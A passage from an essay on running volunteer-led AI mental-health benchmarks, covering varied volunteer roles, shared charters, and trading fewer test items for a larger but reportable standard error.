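Volunteers also don't all have to do the same amount of work. MindBench, a project on AI and mental health described in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), lets people with experience of mental illness either rate answers or help shape the whole project. The coalition holds monthly meetings where such projects share methods and help one another. More than a hundred people got in touch after reading Matias and Price's paper. Volunteers starting a new benchmark could borrow a charter from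 a group like the coalition instead of drafting their own.

If that still leaves too much work, the advisers should write fewer questions before they consider dropping the audit or the limits on vendors. With 300 items instead of 500, each writer's first-year workload falls from 40 hours to 24, and the standard error of a 60% score rises from 2.2 points to 2.8. Readers can take the larger error into account because the project can print it next to the score, which isn't possible for vendor influence that nobody checked.
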